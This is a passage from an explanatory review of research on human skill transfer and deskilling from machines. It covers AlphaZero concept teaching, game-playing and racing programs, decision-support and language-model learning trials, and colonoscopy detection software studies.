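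Among Go professionals, by contrast, the weaker players gained slightly more. Even a low-ranked professional is an expert with good reason to study, whereas a weak player on Lichess may only want to pass the time. Lower-ranked professionals also have more room to improve than champions. Even so, the strongest Go professionals adopted the new corner patterns more fully than the weakest. By 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 67 per cent of those used by the top tenth of players and 53 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Whether a machine narrows or widens a skill gap seems to depend on who makes the effort to learn from it and how much each person still has to learn.

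As in Go, chess players' choices became more alike. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings on Lichess in the 15 days before and after each of 42 website updates. Variety fell after updates to the analysis feature and rose after the others. The fall was only just statistically significant over 15 days, but it was clearer over 30.

### Contests that timing and aim decide

In a fight or a race, a person has to both know the right move and carry it out in time. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined speed of 500 metres a second. In 0.2 seconds, roughly the time a person takes to react to something she sees, they close 100 metres. A machine that responds in 0.04 seconds acts after 20 metres. Aim also matters, because a shot that is off by one degree misses by almost nine metres at a range of 500 metres. A good pilot partly makes up for the delay by predicting where her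 opponent will be, but this works only while he does what she expects.

DeepMind tried to reduce this advantage in AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players build economies and command armies without taking turns. In matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, versions of AlphaStar beat two professionals ten times and lost once. The program reacted after about 350 milliseconds and averaged around 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics objected that this average did not reflect short bursts in battle, when the program directed many units more accurately than a person could by hand. The versions that won could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera around it.

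*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that had to use a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Even under these stricter limits, it placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. This is evidence that much of the program's strength came from its decisions, though the limits did not make its individual actions less precise.

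Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals who played against the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, said it had used strategies he had not thought of. The other, Grzegorz Komincz, said he had realized how much his own play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. His remark fits what happened to chess players who trained with computers.

In August 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. The simulator gave the program exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, which a real aircraft would not have, while the pilot had to find his opponent by looking around in a virtual-reality headset.

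The program often attacked head-on and fired in the brief moment before the aircraft passed each other. Pilots understand this tactic, but their training rules forbid it because the aircraft could collide, and it works only for someone who can aim well enough in that moment. The pilot said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. He changed his approach and lasted longer in the last round, so he may have learned something about surviving against this opponent. One longer round is too little evidence to be sure, and it does not suggest that he could have fought as the program did.

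In October 2021, Sony's program Sophy beat a team of leading drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). Sophy had an exact map of the track and precise data on its tyres and on the cars around it, including those behind. It responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, but could change its steering and speed only ten times a second, less often than the drivers could.

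The researchers tested how much Sophy's fast reactions mattered by training versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three still beat the best human lap time on the track they tested, so Sophy's advantage over a single lap did not depend on reacting faster than a person. A person may still be unable to learn to match it, because the delayed versions kept their exact measurements and consistency. Reaction time could also matter more in a race, where other drivers do unexpected things.

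Emily Jones, one of the drivers, described a specific thing she learned from Sophy. She had been braking later than Sophy before the first corner, but Sophy came out of it faster and reached the next corner ahead of her. She can think this over between races and try it the next day, but she can't learn to keep the tyres at the limit of their grip in every corner of every lap just by being told to.

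In drone racing, the machine also has to cope with the physical world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that the drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift relied on an onboard camera and motion sensors, while the pilots steered by video from their own drones. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 20 metres a second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Swift also left the starting block sooner and flew tighter turns. Pilots can see a tighter line on a recording and try to copy it, but their longer delay means they need a larger safety margin at each gate. One of the three pilots, Marvin Schaepper, remarked that a machine does not get tired, an advantage that pilots cannot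 gain through practice.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It had only one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, so it more likely won through fast responses and precise control than through better information about the course.

The players', drivers' and pilots' comments about these machines are weaker evidence than the Go records. People who have just lost to a machine may be polite, or may overestimate what they learned from a single event. To confirm what Jones said, someone would have to compare her lap times before and after she studied Sophy with those of similar drivers who had not studied it. Studies by Shin and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues made broadly similar measurements over thousands of games, though without a clean comparison group.

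### When a good idea depends on who carries it out

These records support the distinction between ideas that people can study in their own time, such as a corner pattern, and timing or aim that they may never match. Before copying a machine's idea, though, a person also has to consider how much it depends on execution. An earlier braking point can help a driver who steers less exactly than Sophy. But a head-on gun attack, which is a good choice for a machine that will probably hit, is a terrible one for a pilot who will probably miss.

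This problem exists even in chess, where making a move takes no physical skill. An engine's evaluation of a move assumes that good moves will follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players, particularly non-experts, cannot work out.

Suppose an engine prefers a sharp attack that wins 60 per cent of the time if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, but 30 per cent of the time if she misses any of them. A quieter move wins 52 per cent of the time whatever she does. If she has an 80 per cent chance of finding each difficult move, she will find all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the attack will win about 40 per cent of her games, so the quieter move is better for her. The engine's advice would be right for her only if she found each difficult move more than about 94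 per cent of the time.

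## Teaching experiments: passing a machine's knowledge to people

Chess and Go records show that people played better after studying with strong programs, but not how much of the programs' knowledge they acquired. In a teaching experiment, researchers select something a machine has learned, teach it to people and test what they learned.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught knowledge from AlphaZero to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

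### How to find a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves are worth considering, with a search through possible moves and replies. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues examined produces 16,384 of them. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and

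concept score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + …

A high score means that the concept is strongly present in the position.

The researchers found the weights by comparing the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search had chosen with worse sequences it had also examined, so nobody had to name the concept. The weights had to give the chosen sequence the higher concept score at every step. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 2, 0 and 5 after the chosen move and 2, 1 and 1 after a worse one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 meet the condition because they give scores of 5 and 1. Many other weights would too, and the method picks the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. If a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the chosen sequence must have the lower score instead.

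Many of the resulting directions are useless because they apply to a single position or restate what every strong player knows. The researchers therefore searched only positions in which two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, and then filtered the directions twice.

The teachability filter tested whether a weaker program could learn each concept from examples. The researchers collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned the concept faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught it something specific. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

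The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 survived both filters. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights better than patterns from human games could. A concept can pass this filter even if some player has had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts are related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, but argue that the novelty lies in when and how AlphaZero applies them.

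### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, 13 in all. The players first looked for the best move in four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and its calculations of how play would continue. Finally, they solved new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice.

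| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16.

One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that involves small, quiet moves to prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the player had moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, drawing a pawn forward to attack it, and only then retreated to the square the player had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and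 have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn's advance. The player called an idea in another puzzle on this concept useful but "not natural".

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers.

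If teaching had made no difference, at least eight of the ten changes would still have been improvements about 5 per cent of the time by luck. The researchers report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But that standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation across the 13 concepts would give at least 0.3 for the reported rises and falls. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

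It is also unclear what the players learned, because there was no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with world champions, who look for unobvious ideas anyway. Having another group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions could have resolved the question. The researchers made that comparison only for the program that served as a pupil.

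The puzzles before and after teaching were different, so nobody could succeed by remembering answers. The puzzles were allocated at random, so the researchers couldn't put the easier ones at the end. But each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so one set could still have been easier by chance.

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This was a fair test in at least one of the published positions, where only AlphaZero's plan kept White's advantage. In others, another move might have been almost as good, and a player who had learned to guess AlphaZero's style would have scored higher without playing better chess. Testing the players months later, or in games against opponents of known strength, would have shown whether they gained a lasting skill. The experiment does make it plausible that even the best players can learn new ideas from a machine's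 examples, which is roughly what Schut and colleagues claim when they call it a proof of concept.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which they credit with the network's superior play. The knowledge that makes such a program strong may therefore be the hardest to express in terms that players already use. Schut and colleagues avoided this difficulty by teaching with examples instead of words, but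 they relied on world champions' ability to see what the examples had in common. They expect that other learners may need a different method.

### Tips that people followed and tips that they resisted

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, took the opposite approach and reduced a program's knowledge to one short sentence. Participants managed a simulated kitchen, assigning a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. The chef was good at cooking but slow at plating, and the server was the reverse. Participants could learn how long each job took only by assigning it. They also had to decide when to leave a worker idle until a more suitable job came up, which is hard because the effect of a bad assignment appears only later.

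The researchers first recorded how 355 people played without tips. They then used a trained program to estimate how well a game would end after any given action if all later decisions were perfect. This gave them a way to rate each possible tip:

value of a tip = sum over recorded decisions of (outcome after the tip's action − outcome after the player's action)

The algorithm rated every tip of a simple if-then form by adding up the steps it would have saved across players' decisions, then chose the tip with the highest total. A decision adds two if following the tip would have let the player finish two steps sooner, and nothing if the tip does not apply. This method favours preventing mistakes that waste many steps over correcting frequent but harmless ones.

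New participants were randomly assigned to see this tip, no tip, the tip earlier players had recommended most often, or a tip based on a simple count of what an optimal player does most often. In the fully staffed kitchen, which 1,317 people played for three rounds, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. By the last round, 35 per cent of those who saw this tip played perfectly, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw no tip.

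Another 1,011 people lost their chef after two rounds and played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. Without the chef, the best plan required the server to cook two of the burgers, even though the server cooked slowly and players had just learned never to let the server cook.

| Tip in the understaffed kitchen | Source | How players responded | Played perfectly in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
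| Server should cook twice | Algorithm | Many resisted at first, and compliance more than doubled over four rounds | 19% |
| Server should cook once | Experienced players | Most willing to follow it | Under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | Simple count of optimal actions | Relatively few followed it | Under 1% |
| None | – | – | Under 1% |

The tip people liked best, to have the server cook once, was wrong. It also made little difference, because people without any tip had the server cook once about as often. People readily accept a recommendation that matches their intuition, but it may not change what they do. The algorithm's tip was more useful because it contradicted what people believed, but many ignored it for the same reason. One player wrote, "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip". Another did worse after trying it in the second round, tried again in the third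 without success, and ignored it in the last. A single change may not help much until the rest of the plan is adjusted to fit it.

A correct tip could also be unhelpful. Having the sous-chef plate twice is part of the best plan, but people who saw that tip did worse than people who saw none. The tip applied to the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and it did not address the bottleneck, cooking.

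Bastani and colleagues argue that players learned more than the tip told them. Players who received the algorithm's tip increasingly adopted other parts of the best plan that nobody had shown them, such as having the server chop once. This is good evidence that they were not just obeying the tip, although some of these changes may have followed automatically from it, because once the server cooks two burgers, the sous-chef has more time for other jobs and fewer sensible arrangements remain.

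The tip stayed on the screen until the end, so the experiment did not measure unaided performance. The final round also used the same kitchen as earlier rounds. Nobody knows whether these players would have managed without the tip a week later, or recognized a similar bottleneck in a kitchen with different workers.

### Learning as a by-product of advice

Most decision-support systems are meant to improve the decision at hand, and any learning is incidental. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from such a system without a separate lesson. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and judged which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat.

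For each fact, participants answered three questions about different meals. The first measured what they already knew. On the second, they either had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant or, for comparison, answered alone and were told only whether they were right, which teaches people very little. The third, answered without help, measured what they had learned.

In the first experiment, 251 people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they decided. They made better decisions at the time but learned no more than they did without the assistant. Gajos and Mamykina think people had no need to consider the machine's reasons because they already had the answer. The reasons were not obscure, since the explanation was short, clear and directly relevant to the later question.

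In the second experiment, 268 people first made their own choice and only then saw the recommendation and explanation. The researchers expected people to learn this way, since they had to think about the question before they got help. Again their decisions improved but they did not learn.

In the third experiment, with 221 people, the assistant gave the explanation without a recommendation. A participant told that avocados are rich in fat still had to notice which meal contained avocado and draw the conclusion. This time people both made better decisions and learned, and a repetition with 300 people confirmed the result. Gajos and Mamykina compare this result with research by Dey and colleagues on navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows showing them where to turn, but they learned more about their surroundings.

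In these experiments, the equivalent of the aircraft analyst's software would be a display that shows "hostile" beside the image. The alternative would be a display that shows which tail belongs to which aircraft type and leaves her to compare it with the picture. She might learn more about tails this way, but it would take more of her ten seconds.

The experiments have two limitations. The final question came in the same session, so the learning may not have lasted. The Meal Assistant was also always right, although participants knew only that it was right most of the time. With a less reliable assistant, people who thought carefully about its explanations might also have learned its mistakes.

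Recommendations may also harm learning less when people want to improve. Gajos and Mamykina cite a chess experiment in which people learned from recommended moves with carefully written explanations. They suspect this worked because chess players tend to think hard anyway.

### Practice with a language model

A language model can do a student's whole exercise for her, which makes copying easier than a recommendation about two meals did. Randomized trials can test whether students who practise with a language model later do better or worse on their own than students who practise without one.

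*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several of these trials. In a 2025 trial, high-school students with unrestricted access to a language model did better on mathematics practice problems, but worse on a later test without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that guided students largely removed this harm. In 2026 experiments on mathematics and reading, people who had received brief AI assistance did worse immediately afterwards and gave up sooner. In a 2026 programming trial by Shen and Tamkin, developers randomly assigned access to AI while working with an unfamiliar code library learned the library less well than those without access. How they used the AI seemed to matter, but they chose this themselves, so the trial cannot establish which way of using it is best.

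Using AI does not always harm learning, however. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned the programming language Python over ten sessions. Some could use OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code. During training, the Codex group scored 1.67 standard deviations higher, which put its average learner above about 95 per cent of the other group. On a test without Codex immediately afterwards, the two groups scored about the same, with the Codex group averaging 61.3 per cent and the others 62.9 per cent. A week later, the Codex group was 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code, but this difference was only marginally significant.

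A trial with so few learners can easily miss a moderate effect, and the true difference on the immediate test could plausibly have been almost half a standard deviation in either direction. The large gap between the two results is much more certain. Anyone who judged the learners by the programs they produced with Codex would have greatly overestimated what they learned.

In a 2025 trial, 187 dental students in Wuhan spent a week learning operative skills, some from videos alone and others from videos and ChatGPT-3.5. On a virtual-reality test without assistance, the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher, which would put its average student above about three-quarters of the video-only group. One possible reason is that a chatbot can answer questions about a dental procedure but cannot perform it, so these students had nothing to copy. They also had an extra source of instruction,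 whereas in the mathematics trial students could use the language model instead of practising.

Comparisons based on how much people chose to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. In the third phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who found the puzzles difficult were probably more likely to ask for help, so the assistance may not have caused the gap.

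Evidence for guided help has the same problem. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduates in a statistics course by how they actually used a language model, whether with guidance, without restrictions or not at all. On the fourth quiz, which allowed no help, the three groups averaged 73, 57 and 50 points respectively. But the two earlier quizzes showed no comparable gap, and students who followed the guidance may have been more diligent to begin with. The result agrees with the mathematics trial, but it is much weaker evidence because students were not randomly assigned to the groups.

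*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests whether an interface can encourage people to control their own use of a language model. It finds that feedback on how they are learning makes people delegate fewer answers to the model. Less copying would be an intermediate success, but a person can stop copying and still not learn, so the researchers also planned a separate test of unaided performance.

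### What separates learning from copying

Attempting a problem first gives a learner an answer to compare with the machine's, but the second nutrition experiment shows that this is not enough. Its participants did not find out whether their choices were right until the end, and could keep or change an answer without knowing why. In earlier research with the same kind of task, people learned more when they answered first, then found out whether they were right and read an explanation. A first attempt may therefore need outcome feedback to be useful. The grandmasters had something close to outcome feedback, since they accepted AlphaZero as the stronger player and could see exactly where their plans differed from its own.

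Reasons seem to help when the learner has to use them to reach an answer. A kitchen manager had to fit the algorithm's tip into a plan, and a participant given only the fact about avocados had to apply it. Someone given both the answer and the reason can ignore even a good reason. Withholding the answer slows people down and can lead to mistakes, so it suits training better than emergencies.

Testing people on new cases makes it harder for them to succeed by repeating a remembered answer, and it also helps them learn how far an idea extends. A player who has seen AlphaZero's quiet bishop move once may conclude that such moves are good in general, and she needs to see other positions to learn when they are not. The best test includes cases that look different but depend on the same idea, as well as cases that look similar but require another answer. Without the similar-looking cases, a learner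 who applies the idea everywhere will seem to understand it.

Working alone may help students learn as well as test what they have learned. Students have less reason to remember the material if they know the assistant will be available in every exercise, and regularly working without it shows them what they have not learned. The trials do not separate this effect from the others, because most had students work alone only in the final test.

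## Studies of skilled workers before, during and after machine assistance

Most of the teaching experiments lasted a single session or a few weeks. People who use a machine at work may do so for years, and they can lose existing skills as well as gain new ones. To find out how their skills have changed, researchers have to observe the same people working without the machine again.

The most direct evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps (growths on the bowel wall) as she withdraws it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is her adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp.

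Suppose a doctor's detection rate is 25 per cent before she uses detection software and 35 per cent while she uses it. If her rate settles at 30 per cent after the hospital removes the software, she has kept part of the gain, which is skill transfer. If it returns to 25 per cent, the software had no lasting effect, and if it falls to 20 per cent, she has lost skill. We can't tell from the 35 per cent which of these will happen, because it combines what she noticed herself with what the software pointed out.

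Many studies never measure how well people perform after machine assistance is removed. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees at an Austrian hospital found adenomas in 42.9 per cent of examinations with software, compared with 21.5 per cent for trainees who had worked without it two or three years earlier. The paper suggests that AI might make it possible to train doctors without constant direct supervision at an early stage. But nobody tested these trainees without the software, so they may have been no better than their predecessors at finding adenomas on their own. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection rate at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, rose from 27.3 to 29.5 per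 cent after software was introduced. The software remained in use, so nobody knows how well those doctors would then have performed without it.

### Poland: a fall on the days without software

Four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done on software-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors studied had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

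The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69. This means the odds of finding an adenoma, p/(1 − p) for a detection rate p, were 0.69 times as high afterwards as before.

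On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent when they had worked without it a few months earlier. A randomized trial of the same product had found that it raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34 per cent. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software. The doctors may have become less thorough in general, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

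A change in the mix of patients may have affected detection. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they could not adjust for everything that determines who is on a waiting list. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

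In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the study has no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and a quicker look finds fewer adenomas. Chance may also have exaggerated the starting figures. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, in one case by 12 points from 39.7 per cent. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to the same 22.4 per cent. This could mean that the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average when measured again.

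Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They were still using the software on other days and, in the period analysed, had averaged only about 40 examinations each with it. People with decades of practice are unlikely to forget so quickly what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off, and cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while using detection software. A doctor who carries this habit over to days without the software could probably drop it faster than she could relearn a lost skill.

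Such a habit would also affect how to read the randomized trials in which the software looked useful. The software appears to add about three points within the second period (25.3 against 22.4 per cent), but the result with software is still about three points below the doctors' original performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit because the doctors in them were already performing worse without the software. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without software in each trial had used it before.

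### Norway: little change after removal

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

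The experienced doctors hardly changed, while the inexperienced ones improved with the software. The odds ratio between the first and last phases, which allows for differences between doctors, was only 1.03, although the inexperienced doctors seem at first sight to have kept more than half of their gain. Pedersen and colleagues' figures for each doctor show why the two results differ.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before software | With software | After removal |
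|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| – four with 82 to 132 examinations in the last phase | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |
| – three with 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase | 24.7% | 31.5% | 17.9% |

Three of the inexperienced doctors, who had found fewer polyps from the start, did very few examinations in the last phase. Their share of the group's examinations fell from 44 to 12 per cent, which would have raised the group's average detection rate even if nobody had improved. The other four doctors' detection rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent with the software and fell to 38.8 per cent without it.

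The odds ratio of 1.03 is not adjusted for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors saw older patients (a median age of 61, compared with 56 in the first phase) and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors in this study found more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with the disease, so the inexperienced doctors should have found somewhat more in the last phase even if their skill had stayed the same. A full adjustment might therefore have put the ratio below 1.

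The confidence intervals are also wide. For the inexperienced doctors, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.34, which corresponds to anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about seven. For the experienced doctors, it runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall of five points is also possible. Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence of lasting learning or deskilling, but they did not rule out a moderate amount of either.

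The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether ordinary practice during that time hid a loss of skill.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The odds ratios for experienced doctors were 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

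The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors still used the software on other days, while the Norwegian clinics had removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once people work alone again. Their data fit this idea but cannot confirm it. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came on average four months after those with software, so a drop that lasted two or three weeks would hardly show in the average. Plotting each doctor's first 30 examinations after removal separately might reveal such a drop, but seeing it clearly would take many more than 13 doctors.

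The size of the growths counted could also matter. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study left out polyps under 5 millimetres. Detection software mainly helps doctors find small growths, and in Wenzhou most of the gain was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors who rely on software stop searching for small growths, detection would fall by the Polish measure and stay the same by the Norwegian one. The Polish data offer some support for this explanation, since the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). However, Norwegian doctors judged size by eye, and the inexperienced ones may have overestimated it.

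The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose because they never came to depend on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. This does not seem to be true of experienced doctors in general. In Wenzhou, Zhang and colleagues found that experienced doctors benefited from the software and less experienced ones did not, the reverse of the Norwegian result.

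Neither career length nor amount of exposure easily explains why the experienced Norwegian doctors showed a smaller fall than the Polish doctors. The Norwegian doctors each did about 180 examinations with the software, more than four times as many as the Polish doctors did in the period analysed.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without software did not decline after it was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to learn faster. A letter about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors can improve a great deal in three years for other reasons.

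Evidence from other specialities is thinner. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors and AI up to August 2026 and found that only the Polish study directly measured unaided skill after a period of AI use. The search was selective and missed the Norwegian study, so it may also have missed work in radiology or pathology. The radiology trials that Sánchez describes mainly measure assisted work. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Patients benefit considerably, but fewer readings give radiologists less practice, and the detection figures don't measure whether this affects what they can do without AI.

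### Customer-support agents during outages

It is difficult to remove a machine from a workplace on purpose, because employers rarely want to give up something that works, but machines sometimes fail by themselves. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

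Technical faults occasionally stopped the suggestions. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than they had been before they got it. This is evidence that they learned from the assistant during ordinary work, without any lessons. Agents could not choose when an outage happened or save their easy customers for it, so studying outages is closer to an experiment than comparing people who like the assistant with people who avoid it.

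Agents also learn from months of answering customers, so any estimate of how much they learned from the assistant depends on how well the analysis separates the two. Outages are usually short, and an agent might remember useful phrases for an afternoon but forget them within a month. The main measure was problems resolved per hour, which is weak evidence of whether agents understood the problems better.

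Still, one plausible reason these agents kept something that the Norwegian doctors did not is that a suggested reply puts knowledge into words. An agent who has read and sent a good explanation of a login problem 50 times can type it herself, and she sees each time whether it satisfied the customer. A box on a screen shows a doctor where to look in one patient's bowel, but the next patient's polyp will be somewhere else. The doctor could learn from the boxes what subtle polyps look like, but she does not learn from them to keep searching when no box appears.

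### Airline pilots: which skills last

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. With the autopilot off, they steered by hand but followed the computer's instructions. With that guidance off too, they had to work out what to do from their instruments. Finally, according to Inside Science, the researchers shut off everything, and the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

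*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised, but their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display did not. This only partly supports Bainbridge's expectation that operators' physical skills would deteriorate along with their knowledge. Prophet described a similar pattern in 1976 among pilots who took a break from flying. They largely kept well-learned control skills, but within months they lost much of their ability to recall procedures and maintain a picture of their situation.

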